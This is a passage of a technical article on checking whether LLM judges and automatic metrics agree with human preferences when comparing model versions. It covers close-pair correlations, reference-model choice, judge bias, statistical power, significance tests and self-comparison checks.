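If people clearly prefer the first model (a p-value of 0.01) and the metric shows no difference (0.50), the pair contributes 0.51. It contributes the same if the metric clearly separates the models but people do not. On one English–German test set, pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different values, while soft pairwise accuracy gave each metric its own. Soft pairwise accuracy also produced 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics, and WMT, an annual machine translation evaluation, adopted it in 2024. However, it can reward the wrong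 metric when there are too few human votes to separate the models, because the human p-values are then spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. In that case, a metric that shows no difference between any models scores about 0.75, while one that clearly ranks the better model higher in every pair scores only a little over 0.50.

Each of these statistics suits some decisions better than others:

| Decision | What to report | What it leaves out |
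|---|---|---|
| Finding bad answers to debug | Accuracy on pairs, kappa, share of ties | Bias toward a particular model |
| Discarding answers below a score | AUC within each prompt | Where to put the cut-off |
| Choosing between two versions | Pairwise accuracy or tau on close pairs; soft pairwise accuracy if there are many human votes | How much a wrong choice costs |
| Picking the best of many models | tau_AP, and how often people prefer their own top model to the metric's | The order of the other models |

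### Accurate verdicts, wrong ranking

The judge with 85% accuracy, described earlier, led the team to the wrong version only when its errors all favored that version. Accuracy on pairs cannot reveal such a bias. If people prefer model A to model B on 55% of prompts and a judge gets 20% of prompts wrong, its accuracy is 80% wherever the errors fall. If the errors are random, the judge picks A on 53% of prompts. If they all fall on prompts where people prefer A, it picks A on only 35%, which reverses the result. A judge that got 40% of prompts wrong at random would still pick A on 51%, so with enough prompts it would correctly rank A first.

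The metric's win rate for A is the human win rate for A, plus the share of prompts the metric wrongly gives to A, minus the share it wrongly gives to B. Only the difference between those two shares affects the win rate. If people prefer A by 52 to 48, a difference of just over two percentage points in B's favor is enough to reverse the order, and the closer two models are, the smaller the difference needed.

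*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) looked for this kind of bias in 48 judges, made up of eight reward models and ten LLMs with four judging methods each. Each judge scored 63 models' answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, and the paper compared the resulting rankings with one from Chatbot Arena votes. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B with a five-step verbal scale, reached a tau of 0.83, and a reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82. For the LLMs, the judging method mattered nearly as much as the choice of model.

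Judges that did better on RewardBench, a benchmark of single pairs, did not always rank models better. One reason is bias for or against particular models. Gera and colleagues measured this bias as the average difference between the win rates a judge gave a model and its win rates in human votes. Most judges greatly overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. Judges whose bias varied more from model to model tended to rank the models less accurately (a correlation of −0.56). Some of this apparent bias may arise because the voters and the judges saw different prompts.

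Judges can also exaggerate differences between models without changing their order. Where people preferred the stronger of two models about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to do so more than 90% of the time. More decisive judges also tended to rank models better (a correlation of 0.55), and they may let a developer see which model is ahead with fewer prompts. But their win rates are not reliable estimates of the share of users who would prefer a model.

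Gao and colleagues compared the two levels more cleanly because they used the same human labels for both. They ranked 12 judge models by accuracy on single pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset, then by how well each judge's verdicts on that dataset reproduced the human ranking of models. The two orders differed substantially. *Judging the Judges* (2025) also found that judges with high percent agreement with people could still give very different scores from theirs, while small judge models, and even a simple text-matching metric, were reasonably good at ranking models.

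The two levels are still related. Among Han and Kim's five judges, the two with the highest kappa, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite, also had the highest tau with the human ranking, 0.89. Luna was lowest on both, with a tau of 0.17. Opus 5.5, a larger and more expensive model than Haiku, had a tau of only 0.67. Haiku's preferences were therefore closer to those of Arena voters, though its verdicts weren't necessarily more correct.

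The researchers could not tell from tau alone whether the judges' errors were biased. When they simulated judges with the same tie and error rates but randomly placed errors, every real judge's tau fell within the simulated range. Nine models are too few for tau to show the difference. A breakdown by company did show bias. Luna strongly favored Anthropic's models, and all five judges rated models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did. The team should likewise look at the judge's win rate minus the human win rate for each model, since a bias toward one kind of model would show up there first.

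### What happens when the models are similar

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found that researchers tested metrics on easier comparisons than the ones they used the metrics to make. The most common summarization metric, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Papers typically reported an improvement of about half a ROUGE point, but the systems in the datasets used to test ROUGE fell into groups about five points apart.

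Deutsch and colleagues recalculated tau using only pairs of systems whose metric scores differed by less than a set amount. Over all pairs, ROUGE had a tau of 0.45 on one dataset and 0.73 on another. When the scores were less than half a point apart, tau dropped to 0.08 and 0.00, so ROUGE did little better than chance. On one dataset, the tau for BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth.

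Xu and colleagues applied this method to eight chatbot metrics, using Chatbot Arena's May 2024 leaderboard as the human ranking. The comparison matters because, by their count, more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimization (training a model on preference data) reported only AlpacaEval results. Papers typically reported improvements of about two points on most of the metrics. The table gives the tau between each metric and the human ranking.

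| Metric | All pairs | Gap under 10 | Gap under 5 | Gap under 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| WildBench | 0.82 | 0.44 | too few pairs | too few pairs |

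MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10. Its tau fell from 0.79 over all pairs to 0.35 for pairs less than half a point apart, the typical improvement on that scale. For length-controlled AlpacaEval, a tau of 0.87 means that it orders about 93% of pairs correctly, and a tau of 0.20 means about 60%. A two-point gain on length-controlled AlpacaEval is therefore only weak evidence that people would prefer the new model.

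Gao and colleagues found a similar decline among models with similar *human* scores, whereas Xu and colleagues compared models with similar *metric* scores. Selecting by metric score shows developers how likely a small gain on the metric is to be real, while selecting by human score shows whether the metric can detect a small difference that people have found. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, with GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, tau was about 0.25 lower for models within roughly 40 Arena points of each other than for all pairs. A 40-point gap means that people prefer the better model about 56% of the time.

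The invented judge has the same problem. People rank the team's six models A, B, C, D, E, F. These are the judge's win rates:

| Model | B | A | C | E | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 62.0% | 60.0% | 57.5% | 42.5% | 40.5% | 37.5% |

The judge orders 13 of the 15 pairs correctly, so tau is (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73. The team expects successive versions of its model to differ by at most three points. Only four pairs are that close (B and A, A and C, E and D, D and F). Both of the judge's errors are among them, so tau on close pairs is (2 − 2)/4 = 0. One of the errors puts the wrong model first, which lowers tau_AP to 0.50.

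A judge that flipped a coin on the close pairs and got the rest right would, on average, have the same tau of 0.73. Adding a seventh model that is obviously worse than the others would raise tau to 0.81, because the judge would get all six new pairs right. The overall tau therefore depends on the choice of models as well as on the judge, and a developer can raise it by including weak models.

### The choice of reference model

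AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every model with a fixed reference model, often called an anchor. If the reference is much stronger than two models, it beats both on nearly every prompt, so their scores barely differ. Xu and colleagues showed that this happens even with human judgments. From 55,000 public Arena votes, they took only the votes involving one reference model and ranked the other models by their win rate against it. They did this for ten references and compared each ranking with Arena's full ranking. Tau ranged from 0.40 with GPT-4-1106-preview, the reference AlpacaEval uses, to 0.58 with Claude Instant 1.

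Some of that loss must be noise, because each ranking used only a small part of the votes. But GPT-4-1106-preview had the most votes of the ten, so a lack of votes doesn't explain why it came last. In general, references gave the most accurate rankings for models about as good as the reference.

With an LLM judge the pattern was less clear. Xu and colleagues reran AlpacaEval on 46 models with 20 references, sorted into four groups by quality. The average tau over all pairs was between 0.71 and 0.75 for every group. For gaps under two points it was between −0.01 and 0.14, so no group of references solved the problem of close pairs. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found a larger effect, with a bad reference lowering the correlation with human rankings by up to 0.30, about as much as a bad choice of judge. The strongest and weakest models made the worst references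 and middling ones the best. The paper recommends doing without a reference if there are no more than three models to compare or if there is a natural baseline. The team's old version is a natural baseline, so for its actual decision the team can have the judge compare the new version directly with the old.

On 21 models, Xu and colleagues found that WildBench's combined score against its three references had a tau of 0.90 over all pairs and 0.46 over close pairs, those with gaps under two points. With each reference alone, tau on close pairs was −0.33, 0.00 and −0.43. The combined score also uses three times as many judgments, which may have helped more than the variety of references did. When the researchers gave AlpacaEval a mixture of references without increasing the number of judgments, its tau on close pairs stayed below 0.1.

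The tau of 0.46 is also uncertain because it is based on so few pairs. Among the 21 models whose scores Xu and colleagues list, only 11 pairs are less than two points apart. WildBench ordered eight of them correctly and three incorrectly. One more error would have lowered tau to 0.27, and random guessing would get at least eight of the 11 right about 11% of the time.

### How much a low correlation on close pairs proves

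The same objection applies to the low values. MixEval-Hard had a tau of −1 for gaps under 0.3 points, which almost certainly means there were very few such pairs. The pairs also aren't independent, since one misjudged model can put several of them in the wrong order. Deutsch and colleagues had only 16 systems in one dataset and 25 in the other, and they warn that the number of close pairs may be too small for definite conclusions. No single value in the table deserves much weight, but the general decline is better supported because it appears for both chatbots and summaries, for many metrics, and in studies that chose the close pairs in different ways.

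Agreement would fall somewhat on close pairs even with a good metric, because the human ranking is itself uncertain when models are nearly equal. When Deutsch and colleagues ranked summarization systems twice, using different random samples of the human judgments, the two rankings agreed with a tau of only about 0.80 to 0.85 over all pairs, and agreement on close pairs would presumably be lower. So Thomas and colleagues' warning that a disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong applies to rankings too.

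The remedy is to estimate a human ceiling for the same close pairs, much like the noise ceiling for single answers, by splitting the human votes at random into two halves and ranking the models from each half. If each half orders a close pair correctly with probability *h*, and the errors are independent, the expected tau between the halves is (2*h* − 1)². A perfect metric would have an expected tau of 2*h* − 1 against either half, which is the square root of the expected tau between the halves. For example, if the halves agree on close pairs with a tau of 0.36, the ceiling is 0.60. A metric that scores 0.20 against one half is then right on about 67% of close pairs, compared with the 60% that the raw score implies.

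Xu and colleagues did not calculate such a ceiling, so their results don't show how much of the decline is due to the metrics. Gao and colleagues instead left out pairs whose human scores had overlapping margins of error. Performance still fell sharply, so uncertain human rankings probably don't explain the whole decline, although with 18 models they too had few close pairs.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that researchers worry too much about close pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison between two nearly equal texts is almost a coin flip, so a "wrong" verdict is weak evidence against a judge and does little harm to the ranking. In their simulations, every judge agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs, but judges whose errors fell mostly on very unequal pairs produced much worse rankings than those whose errors were evenly spread. They also had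 six small LLMs rank school texts and student essays. The accuracy of an LLM's ranking correlated strongly with how often it gave the same verdict on very unequal pairs when the order was swapped (0.90), but only weakly with its consistency on close pairs (0.25).

This is a good reason not to reject a judge for inconsistent verdicts on similar *answers*, but it doesn't excuse errors about similar *models*. Someone who ranks 200 essays loses little if two neighbors swap places, but the team has only two versions to rank, so a swap would make it choose the wrong one. Brocai and Becker themselves expect close pairs to matter more on leaderboards of similar models. Two models that are close overall can still give very different answers to the same prompt, so the team can check whether the judge gets the clear cases right.

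The models and judges in Xu and colleagues' study all date from 2024 or earlier, so current judges might do better. Han and Kim's study is the closest to a newer replication, but although it used current judges, it did not repeat the close-pair analysis. On the 23 pairs of models with a clear human winner, Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the right one 22 times. Opus 5.5 reached a statistically significant result on 17 of these pairs and was right on 15, while Luna reached one on 14 and was right on seven. But with about 120 votes per pair, a winner was only clear if one model got at least roughly 59% of the votes. The study shows that some current judges are reliable on moderate differences and that newer or larger judges are not automatically better. It does not show how they do on the small differences between successive versions of one model.

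Filling that gap takes about 2,400 human votes on a single pair if the team wants to establish that people prefer one version by 52 to 48. At a dollar each, that is $2,400. The team's 500 prompts with one vote each give a margin of error of more than four points. Deutsch and colleagues recommend spending the money on direct comparisons between similar systems instead of spreading judgments over systems of all kinds. The team would then collect few or no further votes on pairs like A and F, where the answer is already obvious.

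Four close pairs are still too few, however many votes each one gets, because two right out of four is compatible with almost any level of accuracy. The team can make more pairs from its own past training runs, and these will resemble its future decisions more than pairs drawn from six assorted models do. Each pair needs only a few hundred votes, not 2,400. Some human results will then be wrong, but the ceiling allows for that, and the team will learn more about the judge from 20 pairs with moderate evidence than from two with excellent evidence.

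## Test whether the conclusion survives new prompts and whether the metric can separate models

The team's results come from one set of 500 prompts. Another random 500 would give every model a slightly different score, which can reverse the order of two close models. Before the team trusts the judge's choice between two versions, it needs to know how often new prompts would change that choice and how large a lead must be before it is unlikely to be luck. It can find out both without collecting more human labels.

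### How often new prompts reverse a result

Buckley and Voorhees repeated the same comparisons on many sets of queries. They had nine search methods and 21 query sets. Slides by Gultekin, Golge and colleagues lay out the procedure:

1. Choose a measure and a tie threshold, called the fuzziness value. Two scores that differ by less than the threshold count as equal.
2. Compute each method's average score on one query set.
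3. For each of the 36 pairs of methods, record which one scored higher or whether they tied.
4. Do the same for the other 20 query sets and add up the results for each pair.
5. Treat the more frequent winner in each pair as the correct one, and count every result in favor of the other method as an error. The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of comparisons.

One of the measures was average precision. For each relevant document in a ranking, it takes the share of documents up to and including that rank that are relevant, then averages these shares. It made 16 errors in 756 comparisons, a rate of 2.1%. A measure that picked winners at random and never declared a tie would have an error rate of about 41% rather than 50%, because whichever method happened to win more often would count as correct.

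Precision at 30, the share of relevant documents among the first 30, had on average about twice the error rate of average precision. Precision at 10 also has a much larger margin of error. *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2004) explains that it changes only when a relevant document enters or leaves the top ten. An LLM judge that records only which answer won similarly loses information about how much better that answer was.

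An error rate means little without the share of ties, because a higher threshold lowers the error rate but leaves more pairs undecided. A metric that scored every pair as a tie would have no errors. Step 5 also compares the metric only with its own majority verdict, so a metric that always ranks the wrong model higher has an error rate of zero.

In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) estimated how the error rate depends on the number of topics and the size of the score difference. They used a swap method, in which they split the topics into two halves, compared the same two systems on each half, and counted how often the halves disagreed about which was better. Fifty topics make only two sets of 25, so they measured error rates for up to 25 topics and extrapolated to larger sets. The rates were higher than they had expected.

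The same method gives the smallest difference that justifies 95% confidence in the order of two systems. Buckley and Voorhees calculated it in 2004 for three TREC collections. The last two columns express it as a percentage of the best system's score:

| Collection | Topics | Difference needed in average precision | As % of best score | Precision at 10, as % of best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 | 50 | 0.040 | 9.7% | 12.9% |
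| TREC-10 | 50 | 0.047 | 16.6% | 16.5% |
| TREC-12 | 100 | 0.024 | 7.7% | 9.6% |

TREC-8 and TREC-10 have the same number of topics, but TREC-10 needs a much larger relative difference. A rule such as "500 prompts are enough" therefore can't hold for every prompt set, and the team has to measure the noise in its own.

According to Sakai, Sanderson and Zobel (2005) made the swap method stricter by applying it only to pairs of systems that had first passed a significance test. They found that researchers need an even larger difference than Voorhees and Buckley had estimated. It makes sense to require both a significant result, to guard against a lead that is due to luck, and a sizeable difference, to guard against a real lead that is too small for users to notice.

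Recommendations for the number of topics have varied widely. Buckley and Voorhees wrote in 2000 that a good experiment needs at least 25 and that 50 are better. *A few good topics* quotes a 1976 report by Sparck Jones and van Rijsbergen, who considered fewer than 75 of little use and thought that 1,000 were sometimes necessary. Both can be right, since the number needed depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect.

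### What happens with thousands of queries

Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, used far more data than TREC, with about 12,000 queries from a commercial search engine and human grades for the top ten results. They also used five pairs of ranking programs from the company's normal development. Three pairs differed by a major revision, worth more than half a point out of 100 on the usual measures, and two by minor changes worth less than 0.2 points. The researchers considered the larger differences typical of published improvements, but by their account, Voorhees and Buckley had found that experiments with 50 topics can reliably detect only differences of five to six points.

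For each sample size, they drew that many queries at random 1,000 times, with replacement, and counted how often the program its developers thought was better got the higher score. With 50 to 200 queries, that program won in 50 to 90% of the samples. By about 1,000 queries, nDCG over the top five results was consistently higher for the same program in four of the five pairs. The fifth pair tested a small change to the engine's parameters that slightly affected many queries. Its outcome was still uncertain at 10,000 queries, with average precision favoring the new parameters in up to about 85% of samples.

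The other minor change improved the results for some rare queries dramatically and made those for many frequent queries slightly worse. The new program usually scored lower on average precision in small samples and higher in large ones. A small sample contains few or none of the rare queries, so it mostly shows the slight losses. A new version of a language model can have the same pattern, for example if it is much better at an uncommon programming language and slightly wordier everywhere else. A team that tests it on 100 prompts at a time may get the same wrong answer several times in a row and think the result is stable.

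Precision over the top five results gave a different result for this change than the other two measures, even with large samples. Resampling can't show which measure is right, because each gives consistent results across samples. The difference came partly from the cut-off for relevance. When Radlinski and Craswell counted the top three of the five grades as relevant instead of the top two, both precision and average precision behaved more like nDCG.

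### How many prompts the team needs

Suppose the new version's true score, its average over unlimited prompts, is 0.02 higher than the old version's, and the difference varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5. The same figures apply to a direct comparison without ties in which the new version wins on 52% of prompts, since 0.52 is 0.02 above an even split.

The average difference over *n* prompts has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*, which is roughly how far a sample's average tends to be from the true one. With 500 prompts, the standard error is 0.022, slightly more than the difference the team wants to detect. The probability that the better version leads is

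Φ(0.02/0.0224) = Φ(0.894) = 81%,

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed variable is at most *z* standard deviations above its mean. Two separate samples of 500 prompts disagree about the winner whenever one is right and the other wrong, which happens 2 × 0.814 × 0.186 = 30% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for larger samples, with the chance of a significant result in favor of the better version at the usual 5% level.

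| Prompts | Better version leads | Two samples disagree | Significant lead for the better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81% | 30% | 14% |
| 1,700 | 95% | 9% | 38% |
| 2,400 | 98% | 5% | 50% |
| 4,900 | over 99% | under 1% | 80% |

The last column shows the statistical power of the test. With the 2,400 votes mentioned earlier, the margin of error is two points, but a real two-point lead would be significant only half the time. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which takes about 4,900 prompts here.

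The relevant row depends on the decision. If the team has to release one of the two versions and switching costs nothing, it should choose whichever version leads, and with 1,700 prompts that choice is right 95% of the time. If switching is expensive, the team may want a statistically significant result first. With 500 prompts, it would then reject a real improvement of this size about six times out of seven.

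A small test also exaggerates the improvements it detects. With 500 prompts, a difference has to reach 0.044 to be significant, so a true difference of 0.02 will be significant only when the measured difference is more than twice as large. A team that records only its significant gains will greatly overestimate how fast its model is improving.

These sample sizes are affordable with an LLM judge. Comparing the two versions directly on 4,900 prompts takes 9,800 verdicts, because the judge sees each pair in both orders. At the prices given earlier, that costs between about $100 and $490. The team can estimate the standard deviation from its first 500 prompts. If it is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the required number of prompts falls by 36%, to about 3,100. The team should fix the number before it looks at the results, because checking after every hundred prompts and stopping at the first significant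 lead would raise the false alarm rate far above 5%.

### Discriminative power

*Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests* (Sakai, 2007) compares measures by how many pairs of systems each can separate with statistical significance. Unlike swap rates, this method needs no extrapolation, because it uses the whole topic set at once instead of two halves.

The test for each pair is a paired bootstrap. Applied to two versions of a language model, it works like this:

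1. Subtract the old version's score from the new version's score on each prompt.
2. Divide the average difference by its standard error to get a statistic *t*.
3. Subtract the average difference from every individual difference. The new list has an average of zero, as it would if the versions were equally good.
4. Draw as many values from this list as there are prompts, with replacement, and compute *t* for the sample.
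5. Repeat step 4 a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of samples in which *t* is at least as far from zero as the real one.

Some prompts are harder than others for every model. Pairing the scores by prompt and subtracting one version's score from the other's removes this shared difficulty, so the test is less noisy than one that compares two separate averages.

The choice of significance test can decide whether a difference between two systems counts as significant. *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Smucker, Allan and Carterette, 2007) compared five tests on 18,820 pairs of TREC runs. The bootstrap, Student's t-test and the randomization test, which randomly shuffles the labels of the two systems, largely agreed. The Wilcoxon test, which replaces the differences with their ranks, and the sign test, which only counts wins, often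 missed significant differences and could also produce false ones. In one example, two systems had average precision of 0.258 and 0.206 over 50 topics. The first three tests gave p-values between 0.011 and 0.015, while Wilcoxon gave 0.056 and the sign test 0.32. The better system had won on only 29 of the 50 topics, but by larger margins.

Smucker and colleagues advise researchers to test the same statistic they report. When a judge grades answers from 1 to 10, that statistic is the average grade, so the sign test is unsuitable. When a judge only names a winner, it is the win rate, and the sign test is appropriate if there are no ties. The bootstrap works in both cases.

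Testing many pairs of models also makes false alarms more likely. If six models are equally good and the team runs 15 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%. To keep that chance at 5% across all the pairs, Sakai recommends a randomized version of Tukey's honestly significant difference (HSD) test. A program repeatedly shuffles the models' scores within each prompt and records the gap between the highest and lowest model averages after each shuffle. The p-value for any pair is the share of shuffles in which that gap exceeds the pair's observed difference.

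Discriminative power is the share of pairs with a p-value below the chosen level. Because the level is arbitrary, Sakai also sorts the pairs by p-value and plots them as a curve. The more discriminative of two metrics has the lower curve, since more of its pairs have small p-values. The smallest difference that was significant is an estimate of what the metric can detect with that number of prompts. Sakai's toolkit *Discpower* runs the Tukey test and produces the data for the curve.

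Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for every pair of the six models in the example. With 500 prompts and no correction for multiple tests, a lead of 4.4 points is significant, and the judge separates 11 of the 15 pairs, a discriminative power of 73%. A Tukey correction raises the threshold to about 6.4 points, and the judge then separates nine pairs, or 60%. Either way, it can't separate the four pairs that are three points apart or less, which are the ones that resemble the team's decision. Discriminative power, like tau, depends on which models are in the test.

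Li and colleagues use a similar statistic for Arena-Hard called separability, the share of model pairs whose bootstrapped 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Arena-Hard separated about three times as many pairs as MT-Bench. This rule is stricter than an ordinary significance test. If two independent scores have equal standard errors, their intervals stop overlapping only when the difference is 2.8 times its own standard error, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. When the models answer the same prompts, the rule also loses the precision that a paired comparison can provide. Separability therefore cannot be compared directly with discriminative power from a paired test.

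### A metric can separate models for the wrong reason

A metric that counts the words in an answer can separate two versions of a model without measuring whether anyone prefers the longer answers. If the new version's answers are 30 words longer on average, and the per-prompt differences have a standard deviation of 150 words, then more than 99% of 500-prompt samples show a significant difference, compared with about 14% for the LLM judge in the example.

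Sakai warns that discriminative power doesn't show whether a metric measures what its users want to measure. His definition of a metric also excludes anything that uses a system's identity, such as a rule that always prefers one company's search results to another's. Such a rule would separate the two companies perfectly. An LLM judge can behave much like this rule, even when the team hides the models' names, if it recognizes a model's style and tends to favor that style.

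Choosing the most discriminative metric can reduce validity. Chen and Sakai (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics*, tested different assumptions about how searchers add up the value of the documents they read. Metrics that count the expected value per document did very well on discriminative power and on consistency between two sets of topics, while metrics that count only the best document the searcher sees usually did poorly. Yet someone looking for a single fact may care only about the best document. A metric that combines more information tends to be steadier, even if users don't care about all of it.

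Some stability tests also compare a metric only with itself. *Rank-Deviation Quality* (Zhou, Moschitti and Class, 2026) introduced a metric for search results that have a preferred order, and tested it on 12 systems and 5,000 queries for places such as shops and restaurants. With 200 queries, the new metric's ranking of the systems reached an average tau of 0.8 with its own ranking on all 5,000. The best of the older metrics needed 250 queries to do the same. The difference is small, and a metric with a strong, constant bias could have needed even fewer than 200. Agreement on most of the set also proves little about new queries, because subsamples of a fixed set must approach the full ranking as they grow.

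The advantage did not carry over to public TREC data. With 25 queries, nDCG and a version of the new metric both had a median power of about 10%, but with 100 queries nDCG reached 44% and the new metric 37%. The TREC assessors had given graded labels, which nDCG uses directly, while the new metric used only the order of the labels. A developer should therefore measure discriminative power on the prompts and models the metric will be used on, rather than rely on a result from another dataset.

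### Require the significant differences to agree with people

A better test is whether the metric finds the *same* significant differences as people do. *Measuring Hypothesis Testing Errors in the Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* (McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald, 2025) shows how only counting those differences can hide errors. In one example, a cheap set of relevance labels produced ten false positives and ten false negatives, even though its ranking of search systems had a tau of 0.92 with the ranking from human labels. The errors canceled out in the count, so both sets of labels separated the same number of system pairs.

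A false positive is a pair that only the cheap labels separate, and a false negative is a pair that only the human labels separate. False negatives matter because they lead researchers to abandon good ideas. McKechnie and colleagues compared human labels with labels from the language model Llama 3 on the TREC 2020 Deep Learning data and found a respectable tau of 0.855. Llama's labels still missed 384 of the 714 significant differences that the human labels revealed, while adding only three false ones. A developer who relied on Llama's labels would rarely be misled by a significant result but would overlook more than half of the real differences.

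To combine both kinds of error in one number, they propose balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of human-significant pairs that the metric also finds significant + share of the other pairs that it also finds non-significant).

A metric that classified every pair as significant, or none, would score 0.5. Llama's labels scored 0.727, the average of 45.9% accuracy on the significant pairs and 99.5% on the others.

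Balanced accuracy has a serious gap, though, because it records whether a difference is significant but not which system is ahead. A metric can therefore score well while favoring the wrong systems. In the same experiment, the researchers also tried a deliberately crude method that labels a document relevant if many search engines returned it. Its tau was only 0.528, yet its balanced accuracy was 0.726, practically the same as Llama's.

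The team should therefore sort its pairs by direction as well:

| | Judge significantly favors the same model | Judge finds no significant difference | Judge significantly favors the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People clearly prefer one model** | Correct | Missed difference | Reversal |

Li and colleagues use a similar rule to compare Arena-Hard with human votes. When both sources separate a pair of models, the pair scores +1 if they agree on which is better and −1 if they disagree. It scores 0 if either source does not separate the models. The team should also report how many pairs received each score, because an average near zero can mean either that the judge separates almost no pairs or that it is wrong as often as it is right.

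The team can fix most missed differences by adding prompts. Reversals need a different remedy because they are a sign of bias, since chance rarely produces them. With a true difference of 0.02 and 500 prompts, an unbiased judge would significantly favor the worse version in only about 0.2% of samples. In Han and Kim's experiment, half of Luna's significant results were reversals, far more than random errors would produce if the voters' choices were a fair standard.

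If the judge's bias toward the worse version is larger than the real difference between the versions, adding prompts makes the team more likely to choose wrongly. Suppose the new version is better by 0.02, but the judge has a bias of 0.03 toward the old one, so the old version scores 0.01 higher on average. The team then picks the wrong version 67% of the time with 500 prompts and 92% of the time with 4,900.

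### Compare a model with itself

People can't easily say which pairs of models are truly equal, but the team can create such a pair by testing a model against itself. It generates two sets of answers from the same version to the same prompts and runs the whole evaluation as if they came from different models. At the 5% level, about one such comparison in 20 should give a significant result. If the evaluation works properly, there is less than a 2% chance that four or more of the 20 will be significant. Twenty comparisons on 500 prompts take 20,000 verdicts, which cost between $200 and $1,000.

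Comparing two identical models, X and Y, catches hard-to-notice errors in the procedure. If the judge favors the first answer and a bug always puts X first, X will win. If the team scored X in March and Y in June, and the judge's provider updated it in between, the update will show up as a difference between the models. Counting verdicts wrongly also causes false alarms. If the team tests 500 pairs in both orders and the judge picks the same answer both times for every pair, treating the verdicts as 1,000 independent results would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 17%.

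A biased judge can still pass this check. For example, a preference for long answers doesn't affect the result, because X and Y have the same average length. The check also doesn't show whether the prompts represent real use.

### Related prompts

The calculations above treat every prompt as independent, but prompts often come in groups. A log may contain several requests from one user, or 20 variants of the same spreadsheet question. If the new version is better at spreadsheets, it will probably win on most of them, so the 20 prompts provide less evidence than 20 unrelated ones.

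With groups of *m* prompts, the effective number of prompts is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between the per-prompt differences within a group. If 100 users contribute five prompts each and *r* is 0.3, the 500 prompts are worth only 500/2.2 = 227 independent ones. The chance that the better version leads drops from 81% to 73%, and 80% power would take about 10,800 prompts instead of 4,900.

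To account for this, the team should resample whole groups in the bootstrap. When the program draws a user, it takes all of that user's prompts. Drawing single prompts would make the margin of error too small, and comparing a model with itself wouldn't reveal the mistake, since a model has no real advantage over itself on any group of prompts. When collecting new data, taking one prompt from each of 500 users is better than taking five from each of 100.

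Different wordings of one request also form a group. *Retrieval Consistency in the Presence of Query Variations* (Bailey, Moffat and colleagues, 2017) tested how five search systems responded when people expressed the same need in different words. For each of 100 topics, it compared the results for each wording with a central ranking over all the wordings, using rank-biased overlap. The team can similarly have people rewrite 100 of its prompts in three or four ways and check whether the judge still favors the same version. If the winner often changes with trivial rewording, the verdict on any single prompt is weak evidence, although the average over many may still be sound.

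The wording of the judge's instructions is worth checking in the same way. If two equally reasonable sets of instructions produce different winners over all 4,900 prompts, the uncertainty is larger than the margin of error, which only accounts for the choice of prompts.

### Repeated runs of the judge

LLM judges can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The models under test also write different answers each time. As with repeated human labels, running the evaluation again on the same prompts averages out this randomness but not the variation between prompts. If the team runs each prompt *k* times, with new answers and new verdicts, the standard error of the average difference is

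√((*P* + *R*/*k*)/*n*),

where *P* is the variance between prompts and *R* is the variance between runs on the same prompt.

In the example, the standard deviation of 0.5 means a total variance of 0.25 for a single run. Suppose 0.15 of that is variance between prompts and 0.10 is variance between runs of the same prompt. Running all 500 prompts five times raises the chance that the better version leads from 81% to 86%, and unlimited runs would raise it only to 88%. Running 2,500 different prompts once each takes the same number of responses as the five runs but raises the chance to 98%.

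A few repeats are still worthwhile for estimating *R*. The team can run 200 prompts twice, subtract the second result from the first on each prompt, and halve the variance of these differences. Rerunning the judge on the *same* answers shows how much of the randomness comes from the judge. Clearer instructions or a different judge may reduce that share, but changing the judge will help little if most of the variance comes from the answers.

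The significance test must not count repeated runs as extra prompts. The team should first average the runs for each prompt, then resample the prompts.

Many developers set the judge's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. This makes most verdicts repeatable but not more accurate. If a judge would choose answer A in 60% of runs at a normal temperature, it may choose A every time at zero, which hides how close the decision was. Averaging several runs at a normal temperature shows how close it was. The team should compare new versions at the same temperature it used to validate the judge.

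## Allow for comparisons that nobody judged

The team can afford human votes on only some of its 7,500 possible comparisons. If it picks those at random, the missing votes only make the results less precise. But if the missing comparisons differ from the judged ones, for example because most of them involve one model or easy prompts, leaving them out can change which model appears better. Search researchers face this problem on a larger scale, because nobody can read every document in a big collection for every query.

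### Pooling

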